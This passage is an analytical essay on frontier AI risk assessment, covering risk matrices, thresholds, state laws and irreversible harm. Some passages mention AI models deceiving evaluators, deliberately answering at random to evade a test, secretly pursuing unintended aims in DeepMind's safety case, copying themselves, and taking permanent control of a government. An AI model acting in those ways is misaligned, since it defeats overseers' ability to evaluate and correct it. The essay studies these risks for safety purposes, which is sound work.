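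A number can look more precise than it is, and an executive who sees "4.7 percent" may forget the doubts behind it. The assessor can reduce this danger by reporting a range and checking whether the decision changes within it. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people in the next five years range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. At $10 million per death, the loss would be $10 trillion. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $500 million at the low end of the range and $1 trillion at the high end. If it costs $100 million, the developer should buy it whichever expert is right. If it costs $50 billion, the decision depends on the likelihood, and it makes sense to spend money on narrowing the range first.

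This works less well as the losses get larger and the probabilities smaller. At the same rate per death, the death of everyone alive would be a loss of about $80 quadrillion. A safeguard that removed a one-in-a-million chance of that loss would be worth $80 billion, but only $8 billion if the chance were one in 10 million. Whether to spend $20 billion on the safeguard would depend on a difference in probability that no expert can reliably judge.

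## Fourth view: set limits instead of ranking

An organization can also set limits on some harms in advance instead of ranking them against others. An activity that crosses a limit has to stop or change. For example, under US aviation guidance cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A manufacturer can't excuse a higher rate by saying it had more urgent problems to fix.

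A developer using a ranked list spends money on the highest-rated risks first, until the budget runs out. SP 800-30's risk matrix gives a Low rating to an event with Very High impact and Very Low likelihood, so the developer might never address the risk of an AI-made pandemic rated this way. The list also gives the developer no reason to hold back the model in the meantime, whereas a limit determines whether the model may go ahead at all.

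Setting the limit early matters because a company that has already paid to train a model has strong reasons to judge its risk acceptable, whatever that risk turns out to be. Koessler and colleagues point out that this is harder to do if the company has already stated how much risk it would accept.

### Limits on harm, risk and capability

A limit can refer to the size of a harm, to a risk, or to what an AI model can do:

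| Kind of threshold | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | How bad an outcome must be to count | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident |
| Risk | How likely an outcome of a given size may be | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a UK nuclear plant kills a member of the public |
| Capability | What a model may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards or stop | The model helps people plan a biological attack much better than the internet does |

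A harm threshold alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because almost any frontier model might conceivably contribute to 50 deaths. A risk threshold solves this by including likelihood, but any estimate of the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe is very uncertain. Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's capabilities directly. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many people would misuse the model and how well society could defend itself, and governments hold much of that information.

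Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with a risk threshold and working back to a capability threshold. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance a year that its model leads to an attack that kills more than a million people. Suppose the developer also estimates that five groups a year would attempt such an attack and that one in ten successes would kill that many. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 50,000. No practical test could detect such a small increase. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

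In practice, capability thresholds are often not linked to risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers' thresholds reflect the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors, such as who might attack. Some developers treat crossing a threshold as a trigger for halting development or release, while others tighten safeguards and continue.

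### NIST's rule for stopping

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already includes a limit. Under the framework, an AI system's risk is unacceptable if, for example, significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. NIST advises developers to safely stop building and deploying such a system until they can manage its risks well enough. Barrett and colleagues quote this passage to support their own advice that developers set thresholds for unacceptable risk.

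The rule is strict about catastrophes, since it applies even when they aren't imminent. But it is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how many deaths make a catastrophe or how likely one has to be. The looser wording in NIST's 2024 generative AI profile, "large-scale risks could occur", covers nearly every frontier model if read literally, because any of them could conceivably cause large-scale harm. Before applying either version, an organization has to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

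An organization could set limits in SP 800-30's matrix by forbidding some combinations of likelihood and impact instead of ranking them. For example, it could forbid any activity with Very High impact unless the overall likelihood is Very Low. But two severe effects are enough for a Very High impact rating, so this rule could shut down a data center over a fire risk as well as stop the release of a model that might cause a pandemic. The limit would need a higher threshold of harm, stated as a number.

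### The Berkeley thresholds

Raman and colleagues offer a template for such limits. They reviewed evaluation methods and the thresholds that companies and governments had already proposed, then revised their draft after a roundtable in November 2024 and an online workshop in December. The draft covered only malicious use. The final paper also covers harms such as discrimination and mass unemployment, for a total of eight categories. These are five of them:

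| Category | Recommended threshold |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful than existing sources for malicious use |
| Cyberattacks | The model can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or puts new kinds of targets at risk |
| Autonomy | The model can copy itself, or it substantially speeds up research in AI or another sensitive field |
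| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
| Socioeconomic disruption | AI can displace many jobs without adequate support, leaving large groups with no means of subsistence |

Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify failing to take reasonable steps to avoid them. Below that level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing risks against benefits. Crossing some thresholds may only require stricter risk management rather than an immediate halt.

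For weapons, they define "substantially" using human uplift studies, in which some participants plan an attack with only the internet, while others also have the AI model. Experts then grade the plans. The risk is intolerable if, at any relevant stage of an attack, the model adds at least 25 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, or to the plan's score for qualities such as accuracy or completeness. If evaluators compare results with those of human experts, the threshold is halfway between the novice and expert scores, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points. For example, if novices score 20 and experts score 80, the threshold is 50.

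The halfway point leaves a margin of safety. Anthropic had set its own red line where a non-expert reaches expert level. Raman and colleagues prefer to stop earlier because tests can miss some of what a model can do, and users can often get around its safeguards. They are especially cautious about models with published weights because users can modify these models and developers cannot recall them. Developers should also leave a safety margin under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Ziosi and colleagues find that they often don't.

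Even with this margin, 25 points could allow a great deal of risk. Suppose one group every ten years attempts an attack that would kill a million people if it succeeded. A model that raised the group's chance of success by 24 points would stay below the threshold and add 24,000 expected deaths a year. If the attack would kill only 50 people, the same increase would add about one expected death a year. The threshold is the same in both cases because it measures only how much the model helps the attacker, not the number of attempts or victims. Raman and colleagues say that organizations would ideally supplement their thresholds with likelihood estimates and an explicit risk tolerance.

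### How laws and companies define a catastrophe

California and New York set numerical thresholds for catastrophe in their frontier AI laws. For California, the table uses the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For New York, it uses the account of the law in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" is as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

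| Source of the definition | Harm to people | Financial harm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-30, Table H-3 (High) | Loss of life or life-threatening injuries | "Major financial loss" | Federal guidance since 2012 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage in one incident | In force since January 2026 |
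| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| OpenAI's framework, as quoted in December 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Company policy |

In H-3, a single death can rate High, the level for a "severe or catastrophic" effect. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and OpenAI's is thousands. The dosing error that kills 200 people therefore exceeds California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

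California also requires the harm to come from certain kinds of incident. A frontier model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An accidental dosing error and the accidental blackout that kills 200,000 seem to fit none of these descriptions. The case of the paying customer who gets a working model's help with a pathogen would normally count, even though nobody breached the company's systems. SP 800-30 has almost the opposite gap, since it covers accidents in an organization's systems but is hard to apply to misuse of a model that works as built.

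Neither state's definition sets a point at which a developer must stop. Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Each company therefore chooses the limits that the law can hold it to, and it can change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

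SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York opened registration for large developers in November 2026, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Congress could still override these laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

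*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI's definition only partial credit because OpenAI doesn't explicitly link the definition to its capability thresholds or say how many thousands of people it means.

### The number Google DeepMind left out

In an April 2025 paper on AI safety, Google DeepMind defined severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but declined to give a numerical threshold. The permanent destruction of humanity would clearly count, and a fatal self-driving car crash would not, because fatal car crashes happen regularly. DeepMind left society to decide which harms in between are severe.

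This made it difficult for outsiders to check DeepMind's safety claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined the company's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The paper argued that, without a consensus in society, DeepMind has to make clear what scale of harm its argument covers. The review used a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

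The choice of threshold affects whether DeepMind's argument holds. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers replied with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The outage is severe by the reviewers' threshold but would not be by OpenAI's. Their other example, a trading error at Knight Capital in 2012, cost more than $460 million, which is below even the reviewers' threshold.

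DeepMind reasonably argues that a private company shouldn't decide what society must tolerate. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate authority to set risk thresholds. But they note that companies already make this decision implicitly whenever they release a model. DeepMind could have named a provisional figure for the reviewers to test and invited regulators to replace it.

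### Order above and below the limit

A limit doesn't rank risks. If a developer has six risks below the limit and money to reduce two of them, it still has to choose which two. Ranking matters less above the limit, where the activity is supposed to stop. But if the weights of a dangerous model are already public, stopping may not be enough, and someone has to decide which danger to tackle first.

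One reply is to use a limit to decide whether to proceed and a ranking to decide how to spend money on the remaining risks. Many industries set two limits. UK nuclear regulators, for example, consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two limits, many industries require a company to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

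Deciding where to put the limits is harder. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Regulators with decades of accident records differ by a factor of 100,000, so a limit for frontier AI will also depend heavily on who sets it.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed it

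Someone must also judge whether a model has crossed the limit, and test results can be ambiguous. Suppose an uplift study finds that a model adds 18 points to attackers' scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 28. The average is below the 25-point threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues would respond with a larger study to narrow the range.

A larger study won't help if the model can deceive its evaluators. As an early warning, Raman and colleagues suggest testing whether the model can tell an evaluation from real use at least 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They have less confidence in this threshold than in their general one for deception, because a model that recognized the test could deliberately answer at random and score 50 percent.

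The developer also has a reason to make its estimates artificially low, and Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds can encourage this, since everyone can see which estimate would allow a release. They suggest that separate assessors estimate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor could easily steer the total toward the desired answer. Regulators could also check the developer's estimates or make their own. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove the need for judgment. Still, whether a model has crossed a published threshold is a narrower question than whether its risk is "low".

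### Many risks below the limit

Risks can each stay below a limit and still add up to an unacceptable total. If ten developers each release four models a year, and each model has just under a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 250 a year, assuming the risks are independent. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and often have no stated rules for combining them.

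A moving baseline makes this worse. Many developers measure how much risk a new model adds to what already exists, and some compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release may add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, ten releases can add ten points without any crossing the limit. Raman and colleagues object to this practice, particularly for models with published weights. A developer can avoid the drift by using a fixed baseline, such as the information available on the web in 2023.

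The best way to deal with the problem of accumulation is to limit the total risk. US regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for a rocket launch's risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the sum of the old three. A fourth hazard with its own limit would have raised the total permitted risk under the old system, but under a combined limit it has to fit within the 100 in a million. A developer could likewise set one limit for all the ways its models might kill a million people. It couldn't set a limit for its competitors' models, so a limit on the whole industry's risk would have to come from a regulator, as the limit on catastrophic aircraft failures does.

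## Whether the tables put risks in the right order

A manager who works down a list of SP 800-30 ratings assumes that the risks near the top are larger than the ones below them. Four invented events show how far this can be from true:

- A: A fault in a hospital's prescribing software occurs three times a year and kills two patients each time.
- B: An accident with a frontier AI model occurs once in 100 years on average and kills one million people.
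- C: People lose control of an AI system and everyone dies. The chance is 1 in 10,000 a year.
- D: A data-center fire occurs once in 20 years on average, kills five people and causes a major financial loss.

### The four events in the tables

All four are accidents, so the assessor uses Table G-3 to rate how often they occur. Each description already includes the deaths, so the likelihood that harm follows is always Very High in Table G-4.

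The hospital fault occurs between one and ten times a year, which is Moderate in Table G-3. Table G-5 combines this with a Very High likelihood of adverse impact to give an overall likelihood of High. In Table H-3, harm to individuals involving loss of life is one severe or catastrophic effect, so the impact is High. High likelihood and High impact give a High risk in Table I-2.

The other three events are rarer than once in ten years, which is Very Low in G-3. G-5 combines Very Low and Very High into Low. The fire has two severe effects, the deaths and the financial loss, so its impact is Very High. The AI accident and extinction have many more severe effects, but they are also rated Very High because that is the top level. With Low likelihood and Very High impact, all three events are Moderate risks.

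| Event | Occurrence (G-3) | Overall likelihood (G-5) | Impact (H-3) | Risk (I-2) | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Hospital fault | Moderate | High | High | **High** | 6 |
| B. AI accident | Very Low | Low | Very High | **Moderate** | 10,000 |
| C. Extinction | Very Low | Low | Very High | **Moderate** | About 800,000 |
| D. Data-center fire | Very Low | Low | Very High | **Moderate** | 0.25 |

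The right order by expected deaths is C, B, A, D. The tables rank A first and the other three tied. Of the six pairs, they order one correctly (the hospital fault, A, above the fire, D), reverse two and tie three.

The ties are examples of range compression, where risks of very different size get the same rating. Extinction has more than three million times as many expected deaths as the fire, but both are rated Moderate. The two reversed pairs are rank reversals, where the smaller risk gets the higher rating. The hospital fault ranks above extinction, although it has less than a hundred-thousandth of the expected deaths. An assessor who counted each dead patient as a separate severe effect would rate the fault Very High, widening the gap between the two ratings.

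The Moderate rating for extinction is also odd because NIST's description of that level excludes deaths. Table I-3 describes a Moderate risk as one where the event could be expected to have a "serious adverse effect", and Table H-3 defines harm of that kind as injury that does not involve loss of life.

### Where the errors come from

The errors come from two open-ended levels. Very High impact has no upper limit, and Very Low likelihood covers everything rarer than once in ten years. As a result, the tables show almost none of the difference among B, C and D.

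Correcting only one of the two scales can make the order worse. Suppose an organization moves the boundary of Very Low likelihood from once in 10 years to once in 1,000 years. The AI accident and the fire then become Low in G-3 and Moderate in G-5, and their risk rises to High. Extinction stays at Moderate and now ranks lowest of the four, because its likelihood rating is now lower than the fire's but its impact rating is still no higher.

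Table G-5 also introduces an error by raising all three rare events from Very Low to Low. All four invented events are certain to do harm if they occur, so their overall likelihood should equal their likelihood of occurrence.

Of the other rules that NIST allows, taking the lower of the two likelihoods is correct here, but it doesn't help:

| Rule for the overall likelihood | A | B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
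| Table G-5 | High | Moderate |
| The lower of the two | Moderate | Low |
| The higher of the two | High | Very High |

Taking the higher likelihood means treating every event as almost certain. This puts the AI accident and extinction above the hospital fault, but it also puts the fire above it.

Some organizations multiply scores instead of using a lookup table. This works badly with NIST's shorter scale, where Very Low is 0, because any event with a Very Low likelihood of occurrence then scores 0 however many people it kills. The hospital fault would score 5 × 8 = 40 and extinction 0 × 10 = 0. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this among 24 faults of the method. A score of 0 breaks a basic requirement for any measure of risk, that a real risk must score above zero.

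On the longer scale, from 0 to 100, an assessor can avoid the zero by picking a higher number within the Very Low band. But the scale still barely reflects the difference in deaths between extinction and the fire. Very High impact covers scores from 96 to 100, so the assessor can at most score extinction 100 and the fire 96, a difference of about 4 percent.

NIST lets managers break ties among risks with similar ratings by asking what impact to expect from a single occurrence. That would be one million deaths for B, eight billion for C and five for D, which would put the three in the right order. But the question applies only within a group of similar ratings, so all three would remain below the hospital fault.

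### Why no matrix can order every pair

Better ratings in the cells of Table I-2 would remove some of these errors, but the geometry of such tables makes others unavoidable. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzes such tables mathematically and finds that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 percent).

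*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why a risk matrix can put some risks in the wrong order. On a graph with impact along the bottom and probability up the side, risks with the same expected loss (probability times impact) lie on a curve that slopes down from left to right. The cells of a matrix have only horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve has to cut through cells. Wherever it passes between two cells with different ratings, some points in the lower-rated cell carry more risk than some points in the higher-rated one.

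Since perfect agreement is impossible, Cox asked what a matrix should achieve at a minimum. His answer is weak consistency: every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. This has several consequences:

- A cell with the top rating can't share an edge with a cell that has the bottom rating.
- No cell in the lowest row of probability or the lowest column of impact can have the top rating.
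- A matrix needs at least three ratings.

Cox then added two more rules. Small increases in probability and impact shouldn't move a risk straight from the lowest rating to the highest, and equal risks should get the same rating as far as the grid allows. With three ratings, only one arrangement satisfies all the rules in a 3×3 matrix, and only one does in a 4×4 matrix.

That arrangement wouldn't help with extinction, because it gives the lowest probability row the bottom rating whatever the impact. It does this because the row's probabilities extend down to zero, so some of its risks are close to zero. Testing for weak consistency wouldn't reveal the errors among the four invented events either, because it concerns only the top and bottom ratings, and SP 800-30 rates those events High or Moderate.

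### Rare disasters and frequent accidents

Risk matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more harmful events tend to be rarer. Cox called them "worse than useless" in this case because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his example. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and a 2×2 matrix divides them into Low and High at 0.5. A hazard that is Low on both is rated low risk, and a hazard that is Low on one and High on the other is rated medium. Suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.7 then has frequency 0.05, so its risk is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and it is rated medium. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so its risk is 0.14, four times as large, but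 it is rated low. The matrix also gets every other comparison between a medium and a low risk in this example backward, while tossing a coin would get half of them right on average.

The four invented events follow the same pattern, since the deadlier ones are rarer. Many real hazards do too, partly because people have worked hard to prevent the worst ones. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer reproduces on its website, Cox wrote that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence rise together, but that negative correlation between them may be common in practice.

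Vatanpour and colleagues tested this with real data on the risk of catching 12 infections from blood transfusions in Canada between 1987 and 1996. The data suited the test because frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. HIV was very severe but occurred in one in a million donors, while the much milder Epstein-Barr virus occurred in 90 percent.

The matrix did better than Cox's example suggests. It compressed a thousandfold range of risk into its low category, but every infection it rated medium was a larger risk than any it rated low. The researchers found reversals only after they added four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that Cox was right in theory but that the problem had limited practical scope in their case.

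The blood transfusion matrix may have done well because it was built for the data. Each frequency level covered a tenfold range, down to one in a million, and severity also rose in steps of ten. SP 800-30's likelihood scale stops at once in ten years, and its impact scale stops at two severe effects. The transfusion result is therefore good evidence that a matrix can work when its levels cover the whole range of the risks, but SP 800-30's levels don't cover the range of catastrophes.

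### Numbering and category boundaries

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarizes a 2013 paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel on how the oil industry uses risk matrices. From a database of petroleum engineering papers, they selected 30 that recommended a matrix and showed one in use. They found that the ranking often depended on choices unrelated to the risks.

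One such choice is the direction of the numbers. Most of the 30 papers gave the worst level the highest score, but five gave it the lowest. This sounds harmless, yet it can reverse a ranking. Suppose an organization numbers SP 800-30's five levels and multiplies the score for occurrence by the score for impact:

| Numbering | A | B, C and D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Low = 1, Very High = 5 (a high product is worse) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 | A |
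| Very High = 1, Very Low = 5 (a low product is worse) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 × 1 = 5 | B, C and D |

The events and their levels are the same in both rows. The ranking changes because multiplication needs distances between the levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't have. A lookup table such as I-2 avoids this particular problem, since it doesn't use the numbers.

Category boundaries affect lookup tables too. Thomas and colleagues widened and narrowed the ranges in a matrix and found that a small adjustment could greatly change the priorities. They also criticize open-ended top levels. In one typical scale, the top level starts at $20 million, so a loss of that size would get the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis with the same title as their paper, concludes that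 these problems are inherent in the structure of matrices and can't be overcome.

Krisper reaches a similar conclusion and gives two examples of risk inversion, his term for rank reversal. In one, a car leaks half a liter of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 liters every six months. Rating each factor on a four-level scale gives the car a score of 6 and the plane a score of 4, although the plane leaks almost eight times as much oil per year. Krisper puts the car's yearly total at about 100 liters, but half a liter a week is only 26.

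His other example, taken from Cox, shows the opposite error. Under a US military safety standard, a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour rates Medium, while a leak of ten pounds once a week rates High, even though the smaller leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. A matrix can rank either the frequent risk or the severe one too high, depending on where its levels start and how it combines them, so a manager can't correct the errors by always moving rare disasters up the list.

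### The remedies on the same events

Adding AI risk factors to the impact scale does not change how the tables rank the AI accident and extinction. The factors help an assessor recognize an effect as severe or catastrophic, but both are already rated Very High for impact.

Extra severity levels help more, but how much depends on how the organization uses them in the risk matrix. If it still uses the Very High column of Table I-2 for all of them, the ratings stay the same. Managers could then sort the three Moderate risks by severity, which would put extinction first and the fire last, but the hospital fault would still rank above all three.

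Wisakanto and colleagues also replace the matrix. Over one year, their table gives the hospital fault a risk level of 4, and the fire also gets a 4 if it does less than $200 million of damage. The yearly chances of the AI accident and extinction, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, both fall exactly on a boundary between two likelihood bands. If the assessor uses the higher band for both, the accident gets a 7 and extinction an 8; with the lower band, they get a 6 and a 7. Either way, extinction ranks first, the AI accident second, and the hospital fault and the fire tie for third. The table therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, but it ties two risks that differ by a factor of 24.

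The complete order returns when the assessor adds logarithms. A base-10 logarithm is the power to which 10 must be raised to give a number, so the logarithm of one million is 6 and that of 1 in 100 is −2. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so this sum ranks risks exactly as expected deaths do:

| Event | Logarithm of yearly frequency | Logarithm of deaths | Sum |
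|---|---|---|---|
| C. Extinction | −4.0 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| B. AI accident | −2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| A. Hospital fault | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| D. Data-center fire | −1.3 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

An assessor needs only orders of magnitude for this. If they round each logarithm to the nearest whole number, the sums are 6 for extinction, 4 for the AI accident, and 0 for both the hospital fault and the fire. Rounding can shift each sum by at most 1, so it can tie only risks less than 100 times apart and reverse only risks less than ten times apart. These errors are small compared with that of SP 800-30, which ties risks more than three million times apart.

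The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, already does something like this. It adds up ranks for severity, exposure and how easily a driver can control the situation, and Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. He objects that the boundaries between ranks are vague, and that a borderline case can decide whether a manufacturer faces the strictest requirements. AI ratings would have the same problem. If an assessor can't tell whether a chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the sum is uncertain by 2. But the reader could see how much that uncertainty affects the ranking. In the example, extinction would rank level with the AI accident only if its chance were about 80 times smaller, and level with the hospital fault only if its chance were more than 100,000 times smaller.

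An organization can avoid the comparison by setting a limit. If it forbids any activity with more than a 1 in a million chance a year of killing a million people, both B and C have to stop or change. That leaves the hospital fault and the fire, the only pair that SP 800-30 puts in the right order.

### Triage and discussion

People who defend risk matrices rarely claim that matrices measure risk accurately. Julian Talbot (2018), who wrote an essay in their favor, accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. Defenders usually argue that matrices are quick, that everyone can read them, and that they get people talking. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly would keep matrices for starting a discussion about what could go wrong and how well prepared an organization is, provided that the results only inform the decision.

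NIST warns users of SP 800-30 about range compression, though it doesn't use that term. It writes that ratings in words help communicate results to decision makers, but that having so few levels makes it difficult to prioritize the risks. It also cautions that a risk on the border between two levels has to go into one of them, which can significantly affect its priority.

A rough tool can be good enough for deciding which risks deserve a closer look. If an organization examines everything rated Moderate or above, it will examine all four invented events, and a later analysis can put them in the right order. But SP 800-30 also lets organizations set a level of risk that needs no further consideration. If that level is Low and the organization uses the lower of the two likelihoods, it will drop both the AI accident and extinction without examining them closely. A screen for catastrophes would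 need a rule that no event above a certain death toll can be dropped because it is rare.

When Bratvold presented the work on oil companies, practitioners told him that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, he asked why the goal should be to keep risk management simple, and said that matrices "mean we are having the wrong conversation". Thomas and colleagues had looked for published studies showing that matrices improve decisions and found none. This doesn't prove that matrices fail to improve decisions, because few people have tested the alternatives either. Krisper notes that years may pass between an assessment and the event, so organizations seldom find out which method would have served them better.

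Risk matrices can be less crude than the one in SP 800-30. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, acknowledge that matrices can produce perverse public warnings. They keep the format but base the warnings on probabilistic forecasts and add a way to check how well the warnings performed. Forecasters can do this because new weather events occur all the time, which is not true of AI catastrophes.

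*AI Harmonics* (2025) offers a different defense of ordinal scales. It argues that people with different perspectives can often agree on which harm is worse when they can't say by how much, particularly when they compare psychological, financial and physical harm. This is a good reason to use ranks for sorting harms by severity, but it doesn't extend to a risk matrix, which also has to weigh severity against likelihood. Deciding whether a rare disaster should rank above a frequent accident requires judging how much worse the disaster is, and that judgment is implicit in I-2.

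### Whether expected deaths is the right standard

Every claim in this example that the tables misorder risks depends on expected deaths being the right measure. One reason to use that measure is that ISO 31000, an international standard, advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, according to Saeri and colleagues. But Eight to Late observes that people usually state the formula, probability times impact, without justifying it. SP 800-30 defines risk only as a function of likelihood and impact, so a table can depart from their product without contradicting NIST's definition.

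Under the formula, extinction has more expected deaths than the hospital fault if its yearly chance is above about 1 in 1.3 billion. No expert can estimate a probability that finely, yet the estimate would determine whether a remote scenario outranks a fault that is certain to keep killing patients. Anyone who could describe a bad enough disaster could move it to the top of the list with almost no evidence.

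An organization could respond by ignoring every scenario with a chance below some cutoff, such as 1 in a million a year. The result would depend on how assessors describe the danger. A single scenario with a chance of 1 in 200,000 would count, but if assessors divided it into ten variants, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, none of the variants would. A cutoff works better when it applies to the total chance of all the ways to reach the same outcome.

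Ranking risks by expected deaths is also open to objections at ordinary probabilities. It treats a million deaths at once as no worse than a million separate deaths, although a society may find the former much harder to survive, and it does not account for whether a loss is permanent. It is also a poor guide to spending by itself. Vatanpour and colleagues cite David Ball and John Watt, who point out that the best use of resources depends on far more than likelihood and consequence. If a cheap software update would fix the hospital fault, the hospital should install it now, regardless of where extinction ranks.

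Doubts about ranking risks by expected deaths do little to justify SP 800-30's order, because the AI accident's probability isn't tiny. Over a century, the hospital fault would kill about 600 people, while the AI accident would have a 63 percent chance of happening at least once and killing a million. Few people with those doubts would put the hospital fault first. The extinction case is more debatable, since extinction has only a 1 percent chance of happening over the same century.

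The ties are even harder to defend. If the AI accident happened once in 20 years, as often as the data-center fire, the tables would still rate both Moderate, although the accident kills a million people and the fire kills five. Because the likelihoods are equal, there is no need to weigh probability against severity, and any standard that counts deaths would put the AI accident first.

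## Whether irreversible harm needs its own rating

Ranking by expected deaths doesn't measure whether a society can recover. The size of a harm and its permanence often go together, but not always. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, because anyone may have copied them. Yet most published models do little harm, even though publishing them is just as irreversible as publishing a model that can design a pathogen.

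Societies have also recovered from enormous harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Its examples of recoverable disasters include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The Second World War killed tens of millions, yet most of the countries it ruined had rebuilt within a few decades.

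Whether a harm is reversible depends on who or what is supposed to recover. A hospital can reopen after a disaster even though the patients who died can't be brought back. If assessors marked every death as irreversible, the mark would apply to most of the disasters in a risk register and wouldn't help distinguish between them. For catastrophes, the mark is useful only if it means that a society, or humanity as a whole, can't regain what it lost.

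### A loss of control in which nobody dies

Suppose AI systems come to run a country's ministries, courts and army, and nobody can overrule them or switch them off again. Pensions arrive on time, the hospitals work well and nobody dies as a result. This fits the definition of loss of control that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes from the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The paper adds in a note that the impossible cases won't always lead to extinction or catastrophe, though people would be stuck with the result indefinitely.

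An assessor could give this event almost any impact level in Table H-3:

| What the assessor takes the harm to be | Impact level |
|---|---|
| Worse public services, of which there are none | Very Low |
| The government's loss of its power to decide, which is one of its primary functions | High |
| The same loss in the ministries, the courts and the army, counted as separate severe effects | Very High |

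The first reading is hard to defend because Table H-2 lists the loss of government continuity among harms to the Nation. But a ransomware attack that stops benefit payments for several weeks is also rated High. NIST allows the description of a threat event to include duration, so the assessor could add "permanently", but the impact level would stay the same. A manager who saw only the two ratings couldn't tell which loss was reversible.

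### Bostrom's grid

The first version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's risk grid, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, sorts harms by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Among personal harms, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. Among local harms, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal.

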